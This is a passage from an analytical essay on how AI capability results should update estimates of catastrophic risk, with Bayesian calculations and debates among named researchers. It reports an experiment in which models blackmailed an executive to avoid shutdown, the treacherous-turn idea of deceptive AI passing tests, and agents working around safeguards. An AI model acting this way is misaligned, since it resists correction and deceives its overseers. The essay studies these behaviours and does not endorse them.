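| Premises 1 to 3 | 24% | 4.8 |

Most capability results are mainly evidence about premise 1, and no ordinary result makes it certain. The invented chain in the last section produced a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of premise 1. A result with that ratio would raise the probability of premise 1 from 65% to 74%, and the risk from 5% to 5.7%.

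Carlsmith soon decided that 5% was too low. Dividing it by 65% implied that he would put the risk at about 8% if the systems were developed. But when he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of them, he expected to be much more frightened than that. By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. News about feasibility alone could have raised it from 5% to 7.7% at most. If he kept the 65%, his estimate of the risk if the systems were developed must have roughly doubled, to more than 15%.

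A long chain of premises may give too low an answer for other reasons too. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. They are also reluctant to put any premise close to 100%, so adding premises lowers the overall probability. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, while three multiply to 73%. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody built the systems out of scientific curiosity.

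But when an argument has few premises, people can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also saw reason for a lower estimate, because specific stories about the distant future usually turn out to be wrong and because most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### When a result gets past the ceiling

The ceiling depends on $P(C \mid T)$ staying fixed, but that probability may rise if transformative AI arrives sooner than expected, because people would have less time to prepare.

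Suppose someone with Carlsmith's original numbers divides the 65% chance that the systems arrive by 2070 into 15% before 2035 and 50% between 2035 and 2070. They think the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the systems arrive in the early period and 4% if they arrive in the later one, so their total risk is 3% + 2% = 5%. Then a surprising result persuades them that the chance of arrival is 40% for each period. Their total risk becomes 8% + 1.6% = 9.6%, well above the 7.7% ceiling, though the chance of arrival by 2070 has risen only from 65% to 80%.

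A person who reacts strongly to a capability result may be consistent if they think early arrival of advanced AI is much more dangerous, but they should be able to say how much more dangerous, and why. Early arrival could also have an advantage, because the dangerous systems would probably resemble today's models, so safety research on those models would be more likely to apply.

The time to prepare could shrink further if AI systems took over AI research. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about this possibility in a pilot study. They measured progress by "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power the developers of an older model would have needed, using the methods of their own time, to match a newer one. They defined a threefold acceleration as some two-year period before 2029 with as much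 growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| Threefold acceleration, if AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The imagined result nearly closes the gap between the two groups on acceleration. If we treat each median as one person's view, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and hardly at all for the experts. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating humans at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

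The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. When the forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, but the gap between them remained. A superforecaster's estimate of 0.5% would still be far below 18% if it tripled.

The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes. So a result that could settle the two groups' disagreement about speed would still leave them mostly disagreeing about the consequences.

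The medians are not robust, because only 18 people participated and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The events are also imperfect proxies for catastrophe. For example, an economic boom might double energy use.

### Can a more capable model be good news?

A capability result lowers the overall risk if it reduces $P(C \mid T)$ by a larger factor than it raises $P(T)$. With Carlsmith's original numbers, even a result that proved the systems were coming would lower the overall risk if it also brought $P(C \mid T)$ below 5%.

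Matthew Barnett thought that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence of this reassuring kind. His *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned about machines that follow instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes their mother were farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

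Barnett distinguished specifying human values in a form a machine could use from getting a machine to care about them. He thought MIRI had described both problems as hard. Yet GPT-4 usually did what people meant. It could also tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could check its written judgments. He concluded that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had suggested, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

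Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values mattered because it meant there was more to get right. He compared GPT-4's abilities to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be useful if anyone could build the machine, but they are no reason to think that anyone can.

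Soares argued that a superintelligence would need to do more than answer ethical questions as well as a person does, because it would pursue its goal so effectively. Its designers would need a goal that stayed good even when pursued that effectively, and ordinary people can't state one directly.

Bensinger asked how GPT-4's command of language would help anyone control a superintelligence. He also argued that the world corrects an AI system's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A system that reasons poorly will make bad predictions about economics, but one with the wrong goals may still predict well. He thought a system that has learned half of human values faces no pressure to learn the rest. A commenter replied that developers can penalize bad behavior in training just as they penalize false statements.

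The people in this argument agreed about what GPT-4 could do but disagreed about how likely those abilities had been if alignment is easy and if it is hard. Suppose a reader begins with Carlsmith's estimates of a 65% chance that such systems will arrive and a 5% overall risk of catastrophe. The rest of the numbers in this example are invented. The reader thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the systems would carry a 1.4% risk of catastrophe if it is easy and 14% if it is hard. GPT-4 raises the reader's credence that the systems will arrive to 80%.

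| | If Barnett is right | If MIRI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a model like GPT-4 if alignment is easy | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a model like GPT-4 if alignment is hard | 20% | 18% |
| Credence that alignment is hard, afterwards | 25% | 47% |
| Risk if the systems arrive | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The same model lowers the overall risk in one column and raises it in the other. (Yudkowsky's own estimate of the danger is far higher than either.)

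The historical record gives Barnett some support. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. But GPT-4 may have been equally surprising whether alignment is hard or easy, which would make the ratio 1. Soares also regarded choosing what an AI should aim for as less than a fifth of the problem, so in his view solving that part completely would leave most of the difficulty. Barnett's evidence is therefore good evidence about specifying values, but a ratio as high as 3 for alignment as a whole needs a further argument that the rest is easy too.

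Predictions would be more useful than arguments about what people meant in 2008. Barnett asked for a task that humans can do but models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to invent the indirect methods that later researchers proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

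In 2025, Anthropic tested more directly whether models that understand human values act on them. It gave leading models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm, where an executive planned to shut the model down. Many of the models blackmailed the executive, some after noting in their written reasoning that this was unethical. This is consistent with the view that understanding human values doesn't guarantee acting on them. But the researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

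Another result from that year counts somewhat against Bensinger's claim about half-learned values. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Yudkowsky, who hadn't predicted this, thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are tied together. Good behavior may then spread from one area to others, as bad behavior did here.

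An AI system might also be safe enough without sharing human values exactly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith was more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that systems with strange motivations might still refuse to seize power, but he thought that relying on this with systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Barnett went further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, arguing that even AIs with the wrong values would probably campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing human institutions. If he is right, Carlsmith's fifth premise is unlikely even if the first four are true.

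### From a test score to a damage estimate

Some capability results are evidence about potential harm but provide little evidence about transformative AI. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers could do a lot of damage even if it is mediocre at everything else. Estimating the damage requires connecting a test score to events in the world.

The nonprofit SaferAI has tried to do this explicitly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines written scenarios with numerical estimates, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes the procedure. The modelers choose a scenario, break it into parts that somebody can estimate, and estimate each part as it would be without AI. They then choose test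 scores that might indicate how much AI would help, ask experts what a given score implies for each part, and combine the parts into a total.

Suppose 20 groups each attempt a certain attack once a year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. A new model then gets a high score on a hacking test. Experts judge that a model this good would double the chance of success to 4% and draw in ten more groups. The expected number becomes 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, three times as high. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year roughly doubles, from 33% to 71%.

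The least reliable input is the experts' judgment of what the test score means. They have to estimate how likely a particular kind of attacker is to complete a particular step with help from an AI model that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. Few people have relevant experience, and a test problem may leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. Errors also multiply across the parts of a risk model. If the experts overestimate the effect of AI on each of five parts by 50%, the estimated total effect is nearly eight times too large.

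A critic in the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* suspected that it would work better to show cybersecurity experts everything a new model can do and ask them directly for the annual risk. The experts could then use more than test scores, though it would be harder to find out why two of them disagreed. Krys, who defended SaferAI's approach, conceded that its biggest drawback is probably that its risk models are static. After the first successful attack, defenders may fix the weakness or other attackers may copy the method, but the risk models assume a fixed number of attempts per group and so account for neither.

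Researchers can sometimes replace a judgment with a measurement. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with biology tasks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters before and after they saw the results.

A capability that bears directly on one kind of harm can greatly change the estimate for that harm. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts' median estimate of the expected annual damage from self-spreading malicious programs rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, though the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary. General progress had a smaller effect in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which experts expected total cybercrime losses by 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than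 if it is slow.

Neither factor applies to the total risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If one kind of harm makes up a share $s$ of someone's risk estimate, and a result multiplies that part by $k$, the whole estimate is multiplied by $1 + s(k-1)$. For someone who attributes 1% of the risk to computer worms, multiplying that part by five raises the total by 4%, for example from 5% to 5.2%.

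## The arguments for dismissing a result and the arguments for alarm

Few people who react to a capability result estimate a likelihood ratio. Most rely on a general argument that such results should count for very little or for a great deal. A good test of any of these arguments is to ask the person making it which result, stated in advance, would have moved their risk estimate the other way. By conservation of expected evidence, if no result could lower someone's estimate, no result can justify raising it. The same principle rules out lowering an estimate when a new model disappoints if no result could have raised it.

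### Whatever a machine can do isn't intelligence

People tend to stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they often call it "just computation". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mocked this attitude in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Many readers took the title seriously and scolded him for insulting the models.

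Applied to the Riemann proof, the argument is:

1. People thought that proving the Riemann hypothesis required intelligence.
2. An AI system did much of the work by mechanical means.
3. Nothing that a machine can do by mechanical means requires intelligence.
4. So the proof is no evidence that AI is becoming intelligent, or dangerous.

The argument depends on its third premise, which could be used to dismiss any other result just as easily, because all AI systems work by mechanical means. Someone who accepts it can't name a result that would change their mind. It also doesn't follow that a system is not dangerous because it is not intelligent, since a system that breaks into a power company's computers does the same damage whether or not people call it intelligent.

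A recent paper, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, makes a similar but more careful argument about the word "proof". In it, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can follow, share and learn from, which 17 million lines of Lean are not. Philosophers raised much the same objection in the 1970s, when a computer checked nearly two thousand cases for the proof of the four-color theorem, so the standard wasn't invented to deny AI the credit. But it concerns what mathematicians want from a proof. If De Toffoli and Duede are right, the result did little for human understanding of prime numbers, but the system was still able to find a correct argument of that length, and that ability is what matters for a risk estimate.

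One part of the AI effect still holds, and Yudkowsky himself defended it in 2017. People don't know in advance how hard a task is for a machine, so the first impressive tasks that AI completes will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. This is a selection effect, like a company announcing whichever of 20 problems its model solved. On his account, people mostly learned from Deep Blue's victory that a machine could play chess well without methods that carry over to other tasks.

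Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky grants that it is reasonable to ask whether AI had been solving the famous problems that were easy for it, but says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. This is a good answer to the worry about selection, because nobody chose the target after seeing what AI could do. It doesn't address Marcus's objection that mathematics as a whole suits machines because a computer can check the answers.

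Researchers can also make AI look weaker than it is without redefining anything. Samuel Bowman, who studies language models, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers who wanted to counter hype often made false or misleading claims about the limits of current systems, for example by citing old failures as if they were recent. In a 2017 experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage fooled systems that answered questions about it. Later papers kept citing this as a fact about language technology, though newer systems coped much better. Bowman thought such claims would damage researchers' credibility, which they need when they warn about present harms such as biased hiring software, and would leave people unprepared for more powerful systems.

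The same thing could easily happen with a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, which found that AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. According to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an attempt to study tools from late 2025 broke down because programmers left the study or changed what they worked on, for fear of having to do their usual tasks without AI. Someone who cites only the first trial in late 2026 is underclaiming. (The second doesn't show how much the tools help, though. Programmers in the first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.)

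Underclaiming can even cause alarm later. Unexpected results justify the largest updates, so readers who have heard for years that AI systems are weak will be the most alarmed when one does something difficult.

### Too speculative for any result to matter

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is one of the most persistent academic critics of the case for existential risk from AI. People who cite this kind of criticism against a capability result often argue as follows:

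1. The case for an AI catastrophe rests on strong claims that are implausible at the outset.
2. A claim like that deserves more than a negligible probability only if someone supports it with extensive argument.
3. Nobody has done so.
4. So the probability of catastrophe is negligible, and no test result can change that.

Thorstad defends the first three steps. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he criticizes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic attacks a dramatic claim about the future, its defender retreats to saying that the claim must have at least a small chance of being true, such as 1%, and that this is enough. Thorstad thinks people have to justify even the 1%.

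A commenter replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that giving a claim a negligible probability is also a strong position. The commenter thought Thorstad took several such positions without enough support. For example, he seemed to assume that people couldn't possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years.

The weakest step is the end of the fourth, which goes beyond what Thorstad's argument supports. Evidence can still change a low prior unless that prior is exactly zero.

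Calling a claim "speculative" can also mean either that it is improbable or that it fails a strict standard of evidence, and a claim can fail that standard and still be probable. Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumors because strict rules protect people from one another's biases. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. The essay expresses worry about AI catastrophe but some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of existential risk. It argues that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than good AI laws.

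If the prior is low, a single result will usually leave the estimate low. Thorstad's work on the "singularity", the idea that AI could improve itself at an explosive rate, also gives specific reasons for doubt, including that good ideas become harder to find and that a process can't run much faster than its slowest part. Capability results can test reasons like these. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a METR assessment that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Nearly doubling the rate of improvement is far from explosive growth, and ideas may still get harder to find. But the finding was more likely if AI can speed up its own development than if it can't, so it is the kind of result that the fourth step rules out.

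### Slow effects outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for discounting capability results, which they set out in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and they expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The argument goes like this:

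1. An invention changes the world only after people turn it into products, adopt them and reorganize their work around them.
2. These steps are slow, however fast the laboratory work goes.
3. So a capability result is weak evidence that large effects are close.

Narayanan restated the view in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), presented at a machine learning conference in July. He said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

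In a note about an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does, Narayanan lists several things that people conflate: delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating the whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He argues that none of them guarantees the next. His main evidence is that many companies have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode at that point. He expects the same pattern in AI research, because people will still have to do the work that nobody can specify as a task. His team also found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he gives that finding little weight because developers may soon fix the problem.

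*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology, continuous with earlier inventions.

The first premise is the most doubtful one for catastrophic risk. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, though a hospital may need years to adopt it. A dangerous system inside an AI company could cause harm without having any customers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason not to take the Riemann proof as a sign of mass unemployment next year, but a much weaker reason to dismiss evidence about cyberattacks or loss of control.

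Narayanan's exception indicates which results should matter most. If he is right, a system that designed and trained its successor without human help would be much stronger evidence than any theorem. He thinks human bottlenecks help people stay in control, and that people could lose control if the loop closed fully.

### There will be no fire alarm

The best-known argument for acting on the available signs is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay about fire alarms. It begins with an experiment from 1968 in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of eight groups of three students, five didn't react, even when the smoke made them cough. A student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's argument is roughly:

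1. In a group, people often ignore an ambiguous danger because they're afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm helps by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so that everyone knows that everyone knows.
3. No AI result short of AGI itself will be clear enough to do this.
4. So people should act on the ambiguous signs they have.

He supports the third premise with cases in which even the inventors didn't foresee how soon they would succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the opposite error in 1965, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

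Katja Grace rejects the second premise in her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but the person surrounded by actors stayed put. In 1979 ten people died in the restaurant of a burning Woolworths store, apparently because some diners were reluctant to leave before they had finished eating or paid.

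Grace thinks real alarms help mainly by giving people something to point to that doesn't depend on their own judgment. Many such things already exist for AI, including surveys in which the typical researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster, and each makes it a little easier to speak up. She thinks concern grows gradually through evidence, argument and a few people willing to risk embarrassment, but that it grows too slowly because people play down their fear around others. She recommends that people correct for this bias in themselves and look for ways to reduce it in public discussion.

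Yudkowsky and Marcus disagreed about what the Riemann proof meant, which supports Yudkowsky's third premise. But Planned Obsolescence reports that each new model leads more researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously. That is closer to Grace's account than to the image of people sitting in a smoke-filled room.

Both sides agree that groups respond too weakly to danger. That is a reason to act or speak sooner than feels comfortable, but it doesn't raise any result's likelihood ratio. If the signs look the same whether AGI is two years away or fifty, as parts of Yudkowsky's essay suggest, nobody can use them to tell which it is. He doesn't apply this consistently, since he thought the original AlphaGo showed that existing methods went further toward generality than he had expected.

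### Do high stakes make evidence stronger?

Another argument for alarm starts from how bad a catastrophe would be:

1. An AI catastrophe could be worse than anything in history.
2. The worse an outcome would be, the more each sign of it should count.
3. So a capability result should raise a risk estimate by more than equally good evidence would for a lesser danger.

The second premise confuses how likely an outcome is with how much to do about it. The severity of an outcome affects neither its prior odds nor the likelihood ratio. Careful defenders of the stakes argument avoid this mistake by using the stakes only to decide what to do. Thorstad quotes one who holds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, even if a model that deserves 99% credence implies that they are low. Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he admits that none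 of the reasons for doubt is decisive and thinks this uncertainty should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve a risk that someone puts at 1%. Then a result arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3. The two columns differ only in the size of the loss:

| | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate before the result | 1% | 1% |
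| Expected saving from the safeguard | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Worth buying? | No | Yes |
| Risk estimate after the result | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Expected saving from the safeguard | $1.5 billion | $147 billion |
| Worth buying? | Yes | Yes |

**High stakes can justify action even when the estimated probability of harm hasn't changed, but they don't strengthen the evidence.** In this example, the result changes the decision only when the stakes are lower. With $10 trillion at risk, the safeguard was already worth buying before the result. Someone who thinks the stakes are enormous therefore doesn't need to exaggerate a capability result to argue for a cheap precaution.

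Thorstad's objection still has force here, because the calculation depends on the 1% credence, and the size of the loss isn't evidence for that figure over a much lower one. At a credence of one in a billion, the expected saving would be $5,000 even with $10 trillion at risk, and the safeguard would be a waste of money.

Skeptics can make the same mistake in reverse if they treat a result as weak because they fear the laws that might follow. A legislator can reasonably want more evidence before passing an expensive law than a researcher wants before changing an estimate. But the harm a bad law could do doesn't make the evidence weaker. People easily make this distinction with fire alarms. Yudkowsky couldn't recall one in his life that had accompanied an actual fire, but leaving a building takes little effort, so it makes sense to leave even when there is probably no fire.

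### When only bad news counts

Some alarmed readers give full weight to frightening results and none to comforting ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the possibility behind this in 2014 as a "treacherous turn": an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and attack once it is strong enough to win. The one-sided argument built on this idea is:

1. A dangerous system that wanted people to trust it would behave well in tests.
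2. So good behavior is likely whether a system is safe or dangerous.
3. So bad behavior is evidence of danger, but good behavior is no evidence of safety.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises, though both may be true. Suppose a dangerous system would behave well in a certain test 95% of the time and a safe one 99%, and a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the system being tested is dangerous. That estimate should rise to 36% if the system behaves badly, but fall only to 9.6% if it behaves well.

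So it can be reasonable to react strongly to one bad result and hardly at all to a good one, but not to ignore the good one completely. Mowshowitz rightly leaves room for a little reassurance in a heading from his post on the Riemann proof, "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You".

A good result should reassure us less the more easily a dangerous system could fake it. If an early chatbot couldn't plan a deception, its good behavior was solid evidence about that chatbot, though not about its successors. With a more capable system, good behavior is stronger evidence when the test would be hard for a deceptive system to pass. Anyone who dismisses ordinary good behavior should be able to describe such a test.

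It also helps to keep a list of surprises, both worrying and reassuring. In 2023 Carlsmith discussed several predictions by people worried about AI that had since come true, such as companies racing one another and users letting AI agents loose on the internet. He added that the public's sympathy for these worries had pleasantly surprised some of the most pessimistic people.

Skeptics may also argue one-sidedly, counting each harmless product release as reassuring and blaming each disturbing experiment on its artificial setup. Sometimes they are right about the setup. But Planned Obsolescence mentions thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards to finish a task. A skeptic who dismisses all of them should say what would count as a genuine warning.

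### What would have changed your mind?

At a conference around 2017, Yudkowsky listened to a panel of well-known AI researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly answered. One said a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said high scores on the Winograd schema test, which includes the question about the trophy and the suitcase. People who expect AGI soon can answer the reverse question by naming the least impressive thing that would make them less worried if AI still couldn't do it in two years.

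Narayanan and Kapoor do well on this test in one respect. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them moved toward the "normal technology" view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these people might not have understood the view, which is about how slowly society absorbs AI. A weak model is therefore no better evidence for it than a strong model is against it. Because they didn't accept GPT-5 as support, they can consistently remain unmoved by impressive models. Narayanan has also made a falsifiable prediction that even automating every task in most intellectual jobs won't cause a sudden break.

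The same guide is less convincing where it says the core of the thesis is a causal framework rather than any specific impact. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find this almost tautological. No result can count against a tautology, so results can test only the predictions.

Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. The prediction could have turned out wrong, and the Riemann proof fits it. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the system behind OpenAI's October results might be a real step toward AGI or might have no use outside mathematics. He complained that nobody could tell which because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how the system worked, how it was trained or how often it failed. This is a good answer, but it would be better if he also named a task outside mathematics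 that would change his mind.

Flat dismissals are weaker arguments. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in September that AI companies are "many, many key technical innovations away" from superintelligence, if it is possible at all. Without a list of the missing innovations, nobody could tell whether the Riemann proof, ten weeks later, had supplied one of them. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made a much more testable forecast. As Williams recounts, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July of that year. Their forecast was badly wrong, but it was specific enough to make clear that the result should have changed their views.

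The alarmed side has a mixed record too. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's price for somebody settling the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, at least a nineteenfold increase in the odds. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answers it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, thought the old price had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

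Yudkowsky passed part of the test when he welcomed the 2025 finding about insecure code as good news, though he hadn't predicted it. His comparison of the Riemann hypothesis to a canary in a coal mine is harder to judge. Miners are slightly reassured while the canary lives, so each year without a proof should have reassured him too, but only a little, because forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a proof until about 2035.

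His warning about what comes next fails the test as it stands. He wrote that the methods behind the proof may lead to an extinction-level threat "within the unpredictably immediate future". That gives no date, so no number of years without such a threat could count against the prediction. He could make it testable by naming something that AI should be able to do by the end of 2027 if the methods carry over from mathematics to AI research, and by committing to lower his estimate of the risk if AI can't do it.

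## How several results add up

A reader who gives each capability result only a modest likelihood ratio can still end up very worried, because new results keep arriving. Ten results with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds of a catastrophe by about 58, which raises an estimate of 1% to 37%. Real AI results rarely justify such an increase, because they mostly repeat one another.

The multiplication is correct if the results are independent given each hypothesis. For two results $E_1$ and $E_2$, this means that $P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H) \times P(E_2 \mid H)$, and that the same holds with "not $H$" in place of $H$. Dividing one equation by the other gives

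$$\frac{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so weights of evidence add. A ratio of 1.5 has a weight of 0.176, so ten of them have a total weight of 1.76, which corresponds to a combined ratio of $10^{1.76}$, or about 58.

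Most pairs of AI results do not meet the condition, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice. For example, someone who knew for certain that AI would cause a catastrophe this century would still take the news that AI had proved one famous conjecture as a sign that it would soon prove another. So would someone who knew for certain that there would be no catastrophe.

### The limit from a common cause

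Suppose all ten results bear on the risk only by showing that general progress continues. A reader thinks general progress is 90% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. For a single result to have a ratio of 1.5 for catastrophe, it must be about 4.3 times as likely with general progress as without it. The chain calculation used earlier for one result then gives these totals for several:

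| Number of results | Ratio if independent | Risk, starting from 1% | Ratio if they only show general progress | Risk, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.50 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.2% | 1.72 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3% | 1.78 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 58 | 37% | 1.80 | 1.8% |

The second result is as impressive as the first but multiplies the odds by only 1.15, and the third multiplies them by less than 1.04. By then the reader is 99% sure that general progress continues, and further results can barely raise that confidence. **If results matter only as evidence for one shared fact, any number of them can't change a risk estimate more than knowing that fact for certain would.** Here that limit is a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

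### Why varied evidence is better

The philosopher Paul Horwich argued that varied evidence is valuable because it rules out more of the rival hypotheses. As the earlier comparison of hypotheses showed, the Riemann proof doesn't favor broad progress over progress only in fields where answers can be checked, and proving a second theorem wouldn't either.

Suppose a reader gives 40% to broad progress, 40% to progress only in checkable fields, and 20% to stalled progress. They think an AI system has a 30% chance of proving a famous theorem under either of the first two hypotheses and a 3% chance under the third. They give an AI system a 30% chance of running a real company well for a year if progress is broad, and a 3% chance otherwise. Assume that the results are independent given each hypothesis. Two proofs would raise the reader's credence in broad progress to 50%, and ten proofs would leave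 it there. One proof and one well-run company would raise it to 90%.

This comparison meets a condition that Fitelson (1997), in *Wayne, Horwich, and Evidential Diversity*, added to Horwich's account. The hypothesis must make both sets of evidence equally likely, and broad progress gives each pair a 9% chance. Fitelson was answering a counterexample by Andrew Wayne, in which every rival hypothesis made the first set of evidence less likely than the second. The first set still lowered the hypothesis's probability from 20% to 11%, while the second raised it slightly, because the hypothesis also made the first set very unlikely.

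Fitelson also pointed out that evidence can look varied without ruling out any rival hypotheses. If someone is testing a complicated curve against a straight line, widely spaced measurements may all fall where the two cross. Likewise, theorems from ten branches of mathematics look varied, but they don't count against the hypothesis that AI is good only at mathematics. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* (2020) accepts that Horwich's approach explains the value of variety, but only within a relatively narrow domain.

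### One source or several

Evidence can also vary in its source. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models sources that may be unreliable. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true.

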